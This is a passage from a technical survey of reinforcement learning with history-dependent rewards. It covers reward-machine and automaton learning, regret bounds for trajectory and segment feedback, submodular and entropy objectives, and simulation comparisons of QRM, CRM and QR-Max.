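The recorded policy must try every action in every automaton state with positive probability. Any two states that can occur at the same time step must also have a distinguishability of at least some $\mu_0>0$, measured under that policy instead of random actions. According to Cipollone and colleagues, building the automaton then takes on the order of $\sqrt H/(d_{\min}\mu_0)$ episodes, where $d_{\min}$ is the smallest non-zero probability of any combination of automaton state, action and observation at its time step.

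The dependence on $\mu_0$ looks too good to be correct. Telling a fair coin from one that lands heads with probability $1/2+\mu_0$ takes on the order of $1/\mu_0^2$ tosses, and the merging test printed in the paper also needs that many samples.

Once the automaton is known, the number of episodes needed depends on how well the data cover good behaviour. Cipollone and colleagues measure this with a concentrability coefficient C, the largest ratio of how often an optimal policy produces any such combination to how often the recorded policy does. With a standard offline algorithm, order $H^3QC/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough. A variant of RegORL leaves out automaton states that the recorded policy rarely reaches, so it does not depend on $d_{\min}$.

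They also prove that any algorithm needs at least order $H/\mu_0+CH^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes in the worst case. Here $\mu_0$ sums the differences over all continuations instead of taking the largest. The term $H/\mu_0$ comes from noisy parity functions whose secret code grows with $H$. This term grows only linearly with $H$, which fits the point that the difficulty of noisy parity lies more in computation than in collecting enough data.

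*Tractable Offline Learning of Regular Decision Processes* (Deb, Cipollone and colleagues, 2024) shows that $\mu_0$ can be tiny even in a simple task. In the T-maze, the agent starts by seeing a signal that indicates whether the goal at the end of a corridor is up or down. Only the reward at the end shows that the signal mattered. With a corridor of length 10, the quickest route takes 11 moves, and an agent that picks among four directions at random follows it with probability $4^{-11}$, or about one in four million. No other single continuation distinguishes the two signals better, so $\mu_0$ is this small.

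Deb and colleagues instead compare the probabilities of patterns rather than exact sequences. The pattern "a reward of 1 arrives at some point" covers every route to the goal, including those on which the agent wanders back and forth. A random walk takes 220 steps on average to reach the junction, counting each bump into a wall as one step. If the agent always goes up at the junction, this pattern is therefore common after one signal and impossible after the other in episodes of several hundred steps. If the agent turns at random there, the reward follows a different turn after each signal, and a pattern can include that turn. The number of episodes needed then depends on how simple the distinguishing pattern is. They also store the counts in a compressed table, which saves memory when episodes are long.

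### Visiting every state without learning the machine

Both methods assume that the recorded policy distinguishes the hidden states, but neither offers a way to check this. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Murjani and Patel, 2026) proves that the assumption can fail even if the policy visits every state of the true automaton.

They use a smaller T-maze with two actions, "wait" and "run", and two observations, "left" and "right". There are two candidate explanations:

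- In the cue model, the first observation is left or right with equal probability, and the automaton remembers it. Waiting afterwards produces left or right at random, but running always produces the remembered direction.
- In the blind model, every observation is left or right at random, whatever the agent does.

Suppose the recorded policy always waits. Every sequence of n observations then has probability $2^{-n}$ in both models. Someone who initially thought the cue model was three times as likely as the blind one should still think so after a million episodes, even though the policy reaches each of the cue model's two memory states in half of all episodes. Murjani and Patel checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean.

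The agent can quickly find out whether the cue model is true by waiting once and then running. If the model is false, half the time the second observation disagrees with the first, and a single disagreement rules the model out. Each agreement doubles the odds in the model's favour, so ten in a row multiply them by 1,024.

In an ordinary MDP, data that cover every state and action identify all the transition probabilities. To identify a hidden automaton, the agent must also take the right action after the right kind of history, and finding that combination requires comparing the candidate automata. Murjani and Patel give the example of a freight planner who avoids a shipping lane for one period after every late delivery on it. The planner's records include many late deliveries on the lane but no shipments in the period just after one, so they cannot show whether lateness persists into the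 next period. One shipment on the lane just after a late delivery would provide evidence.

### A test for whether data can separate two candidates

Their test, PEC, takes two fully specified automata and a policy.

1. Run both automata side by side from their start states.

2. Search through the pairs of states that they can reach together if the agent follows the policy.

3. At each pair, compare what the automata predict for every action that the policy takes.

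4. If some prediction differs, report the pair and the action. If none differs anywhere, no amount of data from this policy can separate the candidates.

In the small T-maze, the search finds no disagreement as long as the agent only waits. If the policy may also run, the search reaches the pair in which the cue model remembers "left" and reports "run", because the cue model predicts left for certain and the blind model gives it a probability of 1/2. The search time is proportional to the number of pairs times the number of actions and observations, and does not depend on the length of the episodes. (This version assumes that the policy may take the same set of actions after every history.)

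Murjani and Patel used this search to check RegORL's distinguishability assumption in four small environments:

| Environment | Recorded policy | RegORL's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| T-maze | always waits | fails |
| Rotating bandit, whose reward probabilities rotate after each reward | always pulls arm 0 | fails |
| Cheat bandit, where a secret sequence of arms unlocks the best reward | never pulls arm 2 | fails |
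| Rotating maze, whose orientation changes every three moves | always stays | holds trivially |

In the rotating maze, the policy reaches only one automaton state at each time step, so there are never two states to compare. PEC still shows that the data cannot distinguish the two candidates. In all four environments, a policy that sometimes takes the missing action gives a positive $\mu_0$.

These results do not show how often the assumption fails in practice. Each recorded policy never takes one of the actions, which already violates RegORL's other requirement, that the policy try every action. The test also compares only two automata that someone has written down, so it cannot show whether the data rule out every other automaton. If the predictions are estimated from data, small errors make them differ everywhere, so the user must set a tolerance.

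### Finding the missing experiment

An agent that can explore has to try the actions on which the remaining candidates disagree. Random actions eventually do this. Murjani and Patel found that random actions worked as well as a designed experiment in the four environments, where the missing experiment takes two to four steps. To study harder cases, they built corridors of increasing length with the decisive action at the far end. If getting the evidence takes $d$ correct actions, a random policy with two actions succeeds with probability about $2^{-d}$. In a typical run with $d=8$, 25 random episodes changed the odds between the candidates by a factor of about 2.5, while 25 designed episodes changed them by a factor of about $10^{15}$.

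Choosing the most informative action one step at a time can fail. In all four environments, the first action provides no information by itself, so a greedy rule cannot rank the actions. In the cheat bandit, the decisive evidence requires pulling arm 1 and then arm 2, and the greedy rule never finds it. Always pulling the neglected arm 2 also fails. Searching over whole action sequences works, but it takes time exponential in their length. PEC shows how long the sequences have to be.

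*The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) turns exploration by disagreement into an algorithm, MERL, with a PAC guarantee. MERL takes a list of N candidate environments, one of which must be the true environment. The environments can depend on history in any way.

1. Take the best policy for each remaining candidate. For every such policy, compute the reward that each candidate predicts over the next d steps. For $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, d is 67.

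2. Find the policy on which two candidates disagree most. If the gap is more than $\varepsilon/4$, follow that policy for d steps and compare the reward with the two predictions.

3. If all gaps are smaller, take one step with the best policy of any remaining candidate. It must be nearly optimal, because the true environment is still on the list and all candidates predict about the same rewards.

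4. Remove a candidate when its predictions have been wrong by more than chance allows.

MERL looks several steps ahead, so it can plan to pull arm 1 and then arm 2. It also ignores disagreements that do not affect rewards. With high probability, it is more than $\varepsilon$ below optimal on at most about $N/(\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3)$ steps, up to logarithmic factors, and Lattimore and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better for every list. The constants are very large. With two candidates and $\varepsilon=\delta=0.1$, the bound allows hundreds of billions of exploration phases. Planning can take time exponential in $d$. For some infinite classes, including the class of all computable environments, no algorithm has a finite bound.

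### Choosing among candidate memories

A designer who cannot specify complete environments may still be able to list ways of summarising the past. For the coffee robot, these might be "remember nothing", "remember the last two cells" and "remember which items you have collected". Each one turns histories into states, and the agent has to learn the probabilities itself.

*Optimal Regret Bounds for Selecting the State Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (Maillard, Nguyen and colleagues, 2013) studies this problem in tasks that never restart. At least one candidate must make the task an MDP in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The paper's algorithm, OMS, uses optimism both to evaluate each candidate and to choose among them. For each candidate, it computes the highest average reward consistent with the data, as UCRL2 does, and subtracts a penalty for complexity. It then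 follows the candidate with the highest resulting value. If the agent earns clearly less than OMS estimated for that candidate, OMS removes it from the list.

OMS never tests whether a candidate is correct. A summary that leaves out something important can stay on the list as long as it earns what it promises, which does no harm to the regret. If there are M candidates with at most B states each, and D is the diameter of the best correct one, the regret is of order

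$$D\,A\,B^{3/2}\sqrt{MT}$$

up to logarithms. An earlier algorithm, in *Selecting the State-Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2013), explored all candidates equally and had regret of order $T^{2/3}$. *Selecting Near-Optimal Approximate State Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) extends the approach to lists on which every candidate is only approximately correct.

These guarantees are useful for short lists of candidates but not for searching through all automata. Suppose the designer knows that the repeating coffee errand needs four machine states and that only coffee, mail and office matter. Each of the 12 combinations of machine state and event can lead to any of the four states, which gives $4^{12}$, or about 17 million, candidates. With a diameter of 50, the OMS bound exceeds T until about $5\times10^{19}$ steps. If the designer does not know which of the 108 cells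 matter, there are about $10^{260}$ candidates.

Maillard and colleagues think the factor $\sqrt M$ could shrink to a logarithm if the agent could use its experience with one candidate to evaluate the others. Automaton learners do something similar when they merge histories, because each merge rules out many automata at once. But the bounds for automaton learners depend on $\rho$ and $\mu$, which OMS does not need.

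## Proofs for rewards that score a whole trajectory

Structures other than a small automaton can also make a history-dependent reward learnable. For example, a robot's reward may be the electricity it collects on a trip, which is a sum of small amounts even if the robot reads its meter only at the end. A person's rating of the trip may depend on a few features, such as how long it took. A patrol robot may earn points for each zone, but only on the first visit. An automaton for any of these rewards could be enormous, because it would have to track a running total or which zones the robot has visited.

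### Recovering per-step rewards from a total

Suppose the office robot has a solar panel. The energy it collects at each step averages $r(s,a)$, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on its cell $s$ and action $a$. The robot records every cell and action, but it measures only the total energy for the episode. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) gave the first regret bounds for this setting.

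Each episode provides a linear equation. If a trip with three steps at the window and two in the hallway collects 3.5, and a trip with one step at the window and four in the hallway collects 2, then a window step is worth 1 and a hallway step 0.25. The robot's grid has 432 unknowns of this kind and the totals are noisy, so Efroni and colleagues use least squares. Let the vector $x_k$ hold the number of visits to each cell-action pair in episode k, and let $y_k$ be the total. The estimate is

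$$\hat r_k=\Lambda_k^{-1}\sum_{l=1}^{k}x_l\,y_l,\qquad \Lambda_k=\lambda I+\sum_{l=1}^{k}x_l x_l^{\top},$$

where the positive number $\lambda$ keeps the matrix invertible. If two pairs always occur together, the totals cannot show how much each one contributes. This does no harm, because no policy's value depends on the split.

The same matrix measures how uncertain a prediction is. If $x^\pi$ contains the average visits under policy $\pi$, then with high probability the predicted total of every policy is off by at most about

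$$\sqrt{SAH}\;\sqrt{(x^{\pi})^{\top}\Lambda_k^{-1}x^{\pi}}.$$

The second root is small if earlier episodes together contain plenty of data about the visits that $\pi$ would make. It has the same role as $1/\sqrt n$ in the standard optimism proof.

An optimistic agent that knows the transitions can use this error as its bonus, which gives regret of order $SAH\sqrt K$. But the bonus is not a sum over steps, so the agent cannot plan by working backwards, and finding the most promising policy is computationally hard. Efroni and colleagues avoid this with Thompson sampling, where the agent draws a random reward vector centred on $\hat r_k$, with more spread in directions where the estimate is more uncertain, and plans as if it were the true reward. The draw sometimes makes an unexplored cell look better than it is, so the agent goes there and learns about it. Planning is then as easy as in any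 MDP, but the regret bound rises to $(SA)^{3/2}H\sqrt K$.

If the agent must also learn the transitions, the bound is $S^2A^{3/2}H^{3/2}\sqrt K$. Errors in the transition model do not distort the reward estimate, because the least-squares fit uses the agent's actual visits. For the robot with 50-step episodes, this bound is vacuous until about $4\times10^{11}$ episodes.

In *Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) lower that regret bound substantially, to $H^{3/2}\sqrt{SAK}$ when K is very large. An agent that sees every reward can achieve $H\sqrt{SAK}$ if transition probabilities stay the same from step to step, so in the long run hiding the individual rewards increases regret by at most a factor of $\sqrt H$, or about 7 for the robot.

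Revealing reward totals more often within an episode helps surprisingly little. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) divide each episode into m equal segments and reveal the total reward of each one. They prove that the best achievable dependence of regret on the episode length H is essentially the same for every m. One explanation is that regret depends on the totals of whole episodes, and the noise in a 50-step total is the same whether it is reported in one piece or in fifty. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion for large state spaces in which d known features describe each state-action pair. With known transitions, their regret over K episodes is $d\sqrt{HK}$ for any number of segments, and they prove a matching lower bound.

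The robot needs to know where it has been, because without the visit counts there are no equations to solve. Zhuo, Gupta and Nagarajan (2026), in *Learning Markov Decision Processes under Fully Bandit Feedback*, study an agent that sees the total reward but not the states and actions that produced it. Its regret still grows only as the square root of the number of episodes, but with a factor exponential in H, which they prove is necessary.

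### Totals of rewards that keep changing

Least squares assumes that the reward vector r stays the same across episodes. *Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (Lancewicki and Mansour, 2025) lets an adversary choose new losses for every episode and measures regret against the best single policy in hindsight. Its method compares actions directly because there is no fixed r to solve for.

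The method uses $U_h(s,a)$, the average loss over the *whole* episode when the agent takes action a in state s at step h. Planning normally uses $Q_h(s,a)$, which counts only the losses from step h onwards. If the policy ignores the past, U and Q differ by the average loss before step h in episodes that reach s at that step. This difference is the same for every action, so U and Q rank the actions in the same order. A robot can therefore compare left and right at a junction by averaging the total losses of the trips on which it went each way. The argument would fail for a policy with memory. For example, if the robot turned left only after high losses early in the trip, left would look worse than it is.

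With known transitions, the regret is of order $H^2\sqrt{SAK}$ when $SA\ge H^2$, and Lancewicki and Mansour prove that no algorithm can do better. When the learner sees the loss at each step, the best rate is $H\sqrt{SAK}$, so hiding these losses multiplies it by $H$ here. In *Adapting to Stochastic and Adversarial Losses in Episodic MDPs*, Ito, Jamieson and colleagues (2025) give a single algorithm whose regret grows as the square root of the number of episodes against an adversary, but only logarithmically if the losses come from a fixed distribution.

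When the transitions are unknown, Lancewicki and Mansour's bound is $H^3S\sqrt{AK}$, and it is less clear how much seeing only totals increases regret. Li and Tsuchiya (2026) recently established the optimal rate for per-step feedback in *Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Adversarial MDPs with Unknown Transitions*. Their rate seems to count a state separately for every step at which it can occur, as the older bound they improve on does. If so, it is $H^{3/2}\sqrt{SAK}$ in the notation used here, and for the robot the two bounds differ by a factor of about 3,700. Only a factor of about 7 is known to be unavoidable, from the lower bound of $H^2\sqrt{SAK}$ for learning from totals.

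### A success label with a few unknown weights

Now suppose that a person watches each trip and says only whether it went well. This verdict need not be a sum of per-step rewards. Chatterji and colleagues assume that it follows a logistic model,

$$\Pr(\text{success}\mid\tau)=\mu\big(w^{\top}\phi(\tau)\big),\qquad \mu(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\tau$ is the trajectory, $\phi(\tau)$ is a list of d features that the agent can compute, and w contains d unknown weights. For the coffee-and-mail errand, five features might be enough: a constant, whether the robot delivered coffee, whether it delivered mail, how long it took, and whether it entered the stairwell. Chatterji and colleagues assume that the feature vector has length at most 1 and that the weight vector has length at most B, a known number.

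The features $\phi$ summarise the trajectory, as a machine's states otherwise would. An agent that knows $\phi$ is similar to one that knows a machine's rules but not its rewards. Before each episode, the algorithm does the following.

1. Fit the weights to all labels so far by regularised maximum likelihood, which gives $\hat w$.

2. Give every possible trajectory an optimistic success probability. This is the predicted probability plus a bonus proportional to $\sqrt{\phi(\tau)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi(\tau)}$, capped at 1, where $\Sigma$ is built from past feature vectors in the same way as $\Lambda_k$ above.

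3. Add a bonus for each cell-action pair on the trajectory whose transitions are still uncertain.

4. Choose the policy, with memory if necessary, that has the highest average optimistic score in the estimated model.

The proof sums the bonuses over the episodes, as usual. All trajectories share the same weights, so only d independent directions of uncertainty exist. The sum of the feature bonuses therefore grows as $\sqrt{dK}$, up to logarithms and the constants in front of each bonus, and not as $\sqrt{A^HK}$, the rate for unrestricted rewards. The full regret bound is

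$$\Big[H\sqrt{(H+S)SA}+H^2+\sqrt{\kappa d}\,\big(d^3+B^{3/2}\big)\Big]\sqrt K+(H+S)HSA,$$

again up to logarithms. The number $\kappa$ measures how flat the logistic curve can get and is at most $e^B+e^{-B}+2$.

With the five features, $B=3$ and 50-step episodes, the bracket is about 16,900. Learning the weights contributes only 1,400 of that, and the rest comes from learning where the robot's moves lead. The bound is vacuous until about 290 million episodes. With a separate weight for every combination of step, cell and action, $d$ would be 21,600 and the bound would be vacuous until about $5\times10^{31}$ episodes, so the guarantee is useful only if someone has found a short list of features.

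### Why the best policy may need memory

Even if the features add up over the steps, the best action can depend on the score so far, because the logistic curve is not a straight line. Suppose the robot is at a cell near the end of an episode. A safe route adds 1 to $w^\top\phi$, and a risky shortcut adds or subtracts 4 with equal probability. If the score so far is 4, the safe route succeeds with probability 0.99 and the shortcut with 0.75. If the score so far is −4, the safe route succeeds with probability 0.05 and the shortcut with 0.25.

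A planner would therefore have to track the running score as well as the cell. Chatterji and colleagues give an efficient version of their algorithm for features that add up over steps. This version replaces the bonus with one that also adds up, so dynamic programming works again. It also assumes that for every direction in feature space, some policy moves the average features at least a fixed distance that way. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) extends the model from two labels to several, with regret that scales similarly with the number of episodes. It has the same planning problem and restricts its practical algorithm to policies without memory.

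### Where the exponential cost can return

The keypad with a secret code of 20 presses almost fits the logistic model. If each correct press has a weight of 0.25 and each wrong one a weight of −9.75, the right code scores 5 and succeeds with probability 0.993, while a code with one wrong press scores −5 and succeeds with probability 0.007. The model has only 40 unknown weights, but blind search takes about half a million episodes.

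The problem is that $\kappa$ is very large. Pressing 20 wrong buttons scores −195, so B has to be at least 195, and $\sqrt\kappa$ is then about $10^{42}$. The logistic curve is flat at such scores, so a failure gives almost no information about which presses were wrong. A formula with few unknowns avoids the exponential lower bound only if ordinary trajectories produce informative labels.

Du and colleagues show that a flat curve can make exponentially large regret unavoidable. In the binary version of their problem, a person gives a thumbs up or down after each of m segments, and the same logistic curve converts the segment's total reward into the probability of a thumbs up. If each step's reward lies between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$, their upper bound on regret contains the factor $\exp(Hr_{\max}/2m)$, and their lower bound contains nearly the same factor.

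For example, let H be 50 and $r_{\max}$ be 0.2, and let the person judge whole episodes. A policy with a total reward of 10 gets a thumbs down about 5 times in 100,000 episodes, and one with a total of 9 gets about 12, so telling them apart takes a great many verdicts. If the person judges ten segments per episode instead, the exponential factor falls from 148 to 1.6. The lower bound also contains $\sqrt m$, which rises from 1 to 3.2, but most of the gain remains. More frequent feedback therefore helps a great deal when the agent sees only thumbs up or down, though it hardly helps when the agent sees sums of rewards. Liu and colleagues also let the algorithm choose where to cut each trajectory, and their regret bound is still best for equal segments.

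This lower bound does not prove that $\sqrt\kappa$ is necessary in Chatterji and colleagues' bound, because the goals differ. Du and colleagues maximize total reward, so a policy that scores 9 instead of 10 earns one point less per episode. Chatterji and colleagues maximize the probability of a success label, which differs by only 0.00008 between the two policies. Total reward is a simpler goal, which also lets Du and colleagues use policies without memory. Their algorithm runs efficiently and has regret of order $\sqrt K$.

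### When outcomes are almost as good as per-step rewards

Chen and colleagues proved the most general positive result for outcome-only feedback. Their reward is again a hidden sum over steps, scaled so that the total lies between 0 and 1, but the state space may be infinite. The key quantity is the coverability $C_{\text{cov}}$, which is defined by choosing, for each step, one distribution over state-action pairs to serve as reference data for all policies. $C_{\text{cov}}$ is the largest factor by which any policy's probability of visiting a pair can exceed that pair's probability under the best such distribution. In a finite MDP it is at most SA, because the uniform distribution achieves this bound.

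Chen and colleagues prove that about $C_{\text{cov}}\,d\,H^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal, where $d$ measures the size of the classes of reward and value functions the agent considers. These classes must contain the true functions, and updating a candidate value function by one step of planning must produce a function that is also in one of the agent's classes. Under the same conditions, the comparable bound for per-step rewards is smaller by only about a factor of $H$.

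Chen and colleagues' algorithm searches jointly for a reward model and a value function that fit the observed totals, are consistent from one step to the next, and predict a high return from the starting state. They show that the more obvious method, which fits a reward model to the totals first and then explores optimistically with it, can fail no matter how many episodes it runs. A wrong reward model can keep leading the agent to places where it gets no data that would correct the model.

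In deterministic environments the agent does not need a separate reward model. The reward of a step equals the value before it minus the value after it, so a candidate value function already predicts the total reward of every trajectory. The approach also works when people only say which of two trajectories they prefer. If their choices follow a logistic model, the number of episodes needed is of the same order.

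In the same paper's two-step task, learning from outcome feedback takes exponentially many episodes in d. This is consistent with the bound of about $C_{\text{cov}}\,d/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, because the task's coverability must itself be exponential in d. An agent that sees per-step rewards can get around the poor coverage by exploiting the simple formula behind them. If it sees only totals, the task is as hard as finding an unknown direction in d dimensions when only actions close to that direction affect the reward.

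### Rewards for covering new ground

Prajapat, Mutný and colleagues (2023), in *Submodular Reinforcement Learning*, study rewards with diminishing returns, such as the patrol robot's score. A score F on sets of visited states is submodular if, whenever set X is contained in set Y, adding a new state v satisfies

$$F(X\cup\{v\})-F(X)\;\ge\;F(Y\cup\{v\})-F(Y).$$

One of their examples is a drone that surveys gorilla nests, where flying over the same nests twice adds nothing.

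Lin and Zhang's exploration theorem also covers these rewards, but it assumes a planner, and planning for these rewards is hard. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, Prajapat and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a fixed fraction of the best score, OPT, even in a known, deterministic environment. The shortfall can be a factor of nearly $\log\text{OPT}$. *Scalable Submodular Policy Optimization via Pruned Submodularity Graph* (2025) builds on this result.

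The hard part of these cases is finding a good route, much as in the travelling salesman problem. Memory is not the difficulty, because when moves never fail, the best plan from a fixed start is a fixed route, which a policy can follow by looking only at the step count.

Better guarantees exist in special cases. If every state has its own action that leads there with the same high probability from anywhere, an efficient method can guarantee a fraction $1-1/e$ (about 63%) of the optimum. For general environments, Prajapat and colleagues use the curvature c, which measures how far the gain from visiting a state can fall below what the state is worth alone. Their algorithm, SubPO, credits each action with the new ground covered after it and achieves at least a fraction $1-c$ of the optimum. If a zone always keeps at least 40% of its original value, c is 0.6 and the guarantee is 40%. In a pure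 coverage task, however, a zone the robot has already seen is worth nothing, so c is 1 and the guaranteed fraction is zero.

SubPO still did well in most of the experiments. In a two-room building, a version without memory learned to explore mainly one room, while a version that saw its history learned to visit the other room too. A memoryless policy that uses the step count could have solved this task, but the algorithm did not find such a policy. So memory can make a good policy easier to learn even when it isn't necessary.

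### Several robots with overlapping views

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Reward* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives a regret bound for teams whose members' contributions overlap. For example, when several drones watch an area, the reward at each step depends on how many distinct objects they see between them, so an additional drone adds less to a large team than to a small one.

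In this model, returns diminish across drones but not over time. A team that watches the same field all day earns the same reward at every step, so the reward is Markovian in the joint state. The problem is hard because there are so many joint states. Five robots on the 108-cell grid have about 15 billion joint positions and $1.5\times10^{13}$ combinations of positions and moves.

The algorithm plans for one robot at a time, finding a policy for the first robot, then one for the second that maximises the reward it adds to the first's, and so on. With known transitions, this earns at least half of what the best joint policy could. With unknown transitions, the algorithm adds optimistic bonuses, and its regret against *half* the optimum is of order $H^2MS\sqrt{AK}$ for M robots and large K. The bound grows only linearly with M, but a team that always earned exactly half of the optimum would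 have zero regret by this measure. The proof also assumes that the robots move independently, so they cannot block one another.

Extending this to a team rewarded only for seeing new areas would require a record of everything the team has seen, which would bring back the problem of the single patrol robot.

### Spreading visits evenly within one episode

An agent without a reward may try to visit all states equally often to collect data for later tasks. The usual measure of this is entropy, which is highest when visits are spread evenly. *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* (Mutti, De Santi and Restelli, 2022) shows that it matters whether the agent computes the entropy before or after averaging over episodes.

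In their example, an agent starts between two rooms and has just enough steps to tour both. If it chooses a room by looking only at its position, the best it can do is toss a coin each time it is in the middle. Half of its episodes then cover one room twice. Its visits are still even when averaged over many episodes, but the entropy of single episodes is lower. If each room has 16 cells and the middle is ignored, an episode that covers both rooms has an entropy of 5 bits, and one that repeats a room has only 4. The coin-tossing agent therefore averages 4.5 bits per episode, while an agent that remembers which room it has seen gets 5 every time.

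When the objective depends only on state visits averaged over many episodes, memory never helps, because a memoryless policy can match the average visits of any other policy. Optimizing such objectives is also tractable. In *Online Episodic Convex Reinforcement Learning*, Moreno, Eldowa and colleagues (2025) achieve near-optimal regret for a broad class of them without knowing the transitions. But policies with the same average visits can still produce different combinations of states within an episode, and those combinations determine the entropy of a single episode.

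As in the coffee errand, the step count can replace memory if moves never fail. The agent goes left at the start and right halfway through. This is consistent with Mutti and colleagues' theorem, which shows a strict advantage for memory only where the best memoryless policy has to randomise, for example because the agent sometimes slips.

Mutti and colleagues also prove that finding the best policy with memory is NP-hard. Their proof uses partially observable decision processes, but a shorter argument also works. In a deterministic environment with n states and n state visits per episode, the entropy is highest exactly when the route visits every state once. A fast way to compute the best policy would therefore also decide whether a network has a route that visits every point once, which is an NP-complete problem.

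A policy that remembers only the last few states is a possible compromise. In a three-state version of the two rooms, Mutti and colleagues find that remembering two states is enough to choose perfectly. In a small river where the agent swims against the current, a policy that remembers less than the whole episode loses some entropy, because the best use of the remaining steps depends on how long the agent took to get upstream.

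## Simulations in which the agent sees the machine's state

On a 108-cell grid, most of the regret bounds in the previous sections are vacuous until the robot has taken billions of steps or more. Simulations show how the same algorithms perform over far fewer steps. In all the simulations below, the agent sees the machine's state at every step, and some algorithms also receive the machine's rules.

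### Test environments

OfficeWorld is the most common test. It has coffee, mail, an office, four marked locations (A to D), and decorations that break and end the episode if the robot steps on them. The RiverSwim chains have 5 to 20 states, and a swimmer going upstream usually advances with probability 0.35 and otherwise stays put or drifts back. The warehouse of Lin and Zhang, where an item may not be ready when the robot arrives, has 9 to 25 cells.

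Researchers measure success by regret, by average reward per step, or by the number of steps until the learned policy matches the optimal one. On grids and chains they compute the optimal policy from the true model, which requires a small environment. The algorithms also keep large tables. For a 15×15 grid with 250-step episodes, Trapasso and colleagues calculate that PSRL and OPSRL, two methods based on Thompson sampling, would store 50.6 million numbers, compared with 204,000 for QR-Max. They ran those two methods only on their smallest map.

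### Replaying each step for every machine state

The first algorithm designed for reward machines was QRM (Q-learning for reward machines), which Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018. Ordinary Q-learning on the product process keeps a table $v(s,q,a)$ of estimated returns and corrects one entry after each step. QRM uses the fact that the robot's move would have been the same in any machine state. After a move from s to s' with label $\sigma$, it computes what the machine would have done in every state q, and updates all of them:

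$$v(s,q,a)\;\leftarrow\;(1-\alpha)\,v(s,q,a)+\alpha\Big(\rho(q,\sigma)+\gamma\max_{a'}v(s',\delta(q,\sigma),a')\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate.

If the robot enters the office from (4,5) carrying nothing, Q-learning records that the move earned 0 in the state NOTHING. QRM also records that the same move would have earned 1 in the state BOTH. With QRM, the robot may have learned the way to the office before it first has both items.

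The later version, called counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM), feeds the replayed steps to any learning algorithm that can use data from other policies. With tables, CRM is identical to QRM, and it converges to an optimal policy if the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often. With neural networks, QRM trains a separate network for each machine state, while CRM trains a single network that takes the machine state as an input.

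Replay affects where the robot goes only through the values it learns. The robot takes the action with the highest value 90% of the time and a random action otherwise. In their grid tests, Toro Icarte and colleagues also used a crude form of optimism that is separate from replay. They started every value at 2, which is more than the robot can earn from an errand with a reward of 1, so untried actions look attractive.

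### Where replay helped and where it did not

Toro Icarte and colleagues compared CRM with Q-learning on the product in 60 runs on OfficeWorld. When the agent had to learn four tasks in rotation, CRM soon solved all of them optimally, while Q-learning did far worse. The gap was smaller when the agent had to learn only the coffee-and-mail errand. It was much larger on ten random maps of a Minecraft-like grid, where the agent gathers materials and makes objects from them, and rewards are rarer.

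The simulations also included HRM, a hierarchical method that learns a separate policy for each transition of the machine and gives a bonus when that transition occurs. HRM often learned faster at first but settled on worse overall policies, because each transition's policy is trained to reach that transition quickly, regardless of what comes next.

Two tasks with HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, show when replay is useful. In the first, the robot ran back and forth between two points and received a reward of 1,000 for each lap. By the end of training, it completed about 9 laps per episode with replay and about 6 with HRM. The robot often reached one point while heading for the other, and replay let it learn from those accidents.

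In the second task, the robot had to pass a series of points and received a reward of 1,000 only at the last one. Until it reached that point, no replayed step contained the reward, whatever machine state the step was replayed for. HRM gave a bonus at every point and learned to reach the last one in under 90 steps. With replay alone, some runs reached it in 120 steps, but the results were unreliable.

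### How many steps QR-Max needed

Trapasso and colleagues compared QR-Max, which shares its movement counts across machine states, with QRM and with general algorithms running on the product process. Each move had a 20% chance of not taking the robot where it intended to go. At regular intervals they ran the learned policy and the optimal policy for 10,000 episodes each and compared the returns with a Welch t-test. They stopped training when the difference was not significant at the 10% level. The table gives the mean number of training steps over 10 seeds. The range for UCBVI covers three versions of its bonus.

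| Map and task | QR-Max | QR-MaxRM | R-Max on product | QRM | UCBVI on product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10×10, letter, then coffee, then office | 14,483 | 4,150 | 49,759 | 162,040 | 142,015–191,983 |
| 12×9, long errand | 24,222 | 3,125 | 272,080 | 225,140 | 250,800–1,320,070 |
| 12×12, long errand | 83,076 | 3,767 | 723,441 | 438,213 | 1,150,000–1,890,000 |
| 15×15, long errand | 159,597 | 5,806 | 1,581,301 | 891,160 | 1,410,000–2,030,000 |
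| 15×15, two coffee machines | 20,150 | 5,630 | 82,000 | 9,910,340 | 80,160–101,120 |

In the long errand, the robot visits A, B, C and D in order, then collects coffee and mail in either order, and finally goes to the office. On the 12×9 map, QR-Max needed about a ninth as many steps as QRM, even though only QRM had the machine's rules. The comparison favors UCBVI in one respect, because Trapasso and colleagues set its episode length using the length of the optimal path.

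The exact figures depend on the stopping rule. Failing to find a difference between two policies does not show that they are equally good, and repeating the test makes a slightly worse policy more likely to pass. In another series, with 30 seeds and a different evaluation, QR-Max took 38,312 steps on the 12×9 long errand instead of 24,222.

The target policy also seems inconsistent with the stated rewards. On that map it completes the long errand in only 15% of episodes, presumably because slips push the robot onto decorations. Breaking a decoration is supposed to subtract 100 from the reward, while finishing the errand adds 1. A robot that stayed in a safe corner would then score higher than one following this policy, so Trapasso and colleagues apparently left the penalty out when they computed the policy.

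### Measured savings and predicted savings

According to the PAC analysis of QR-Max, with four actions and thresholds of 39 visits for a move and one for a machine reaction, R-Max on the product needs

$$\frac{4\cdot 39\,SQ}{4\cdot 39\,S+SQ}=\frac{156\,Q}{156+Q}$$

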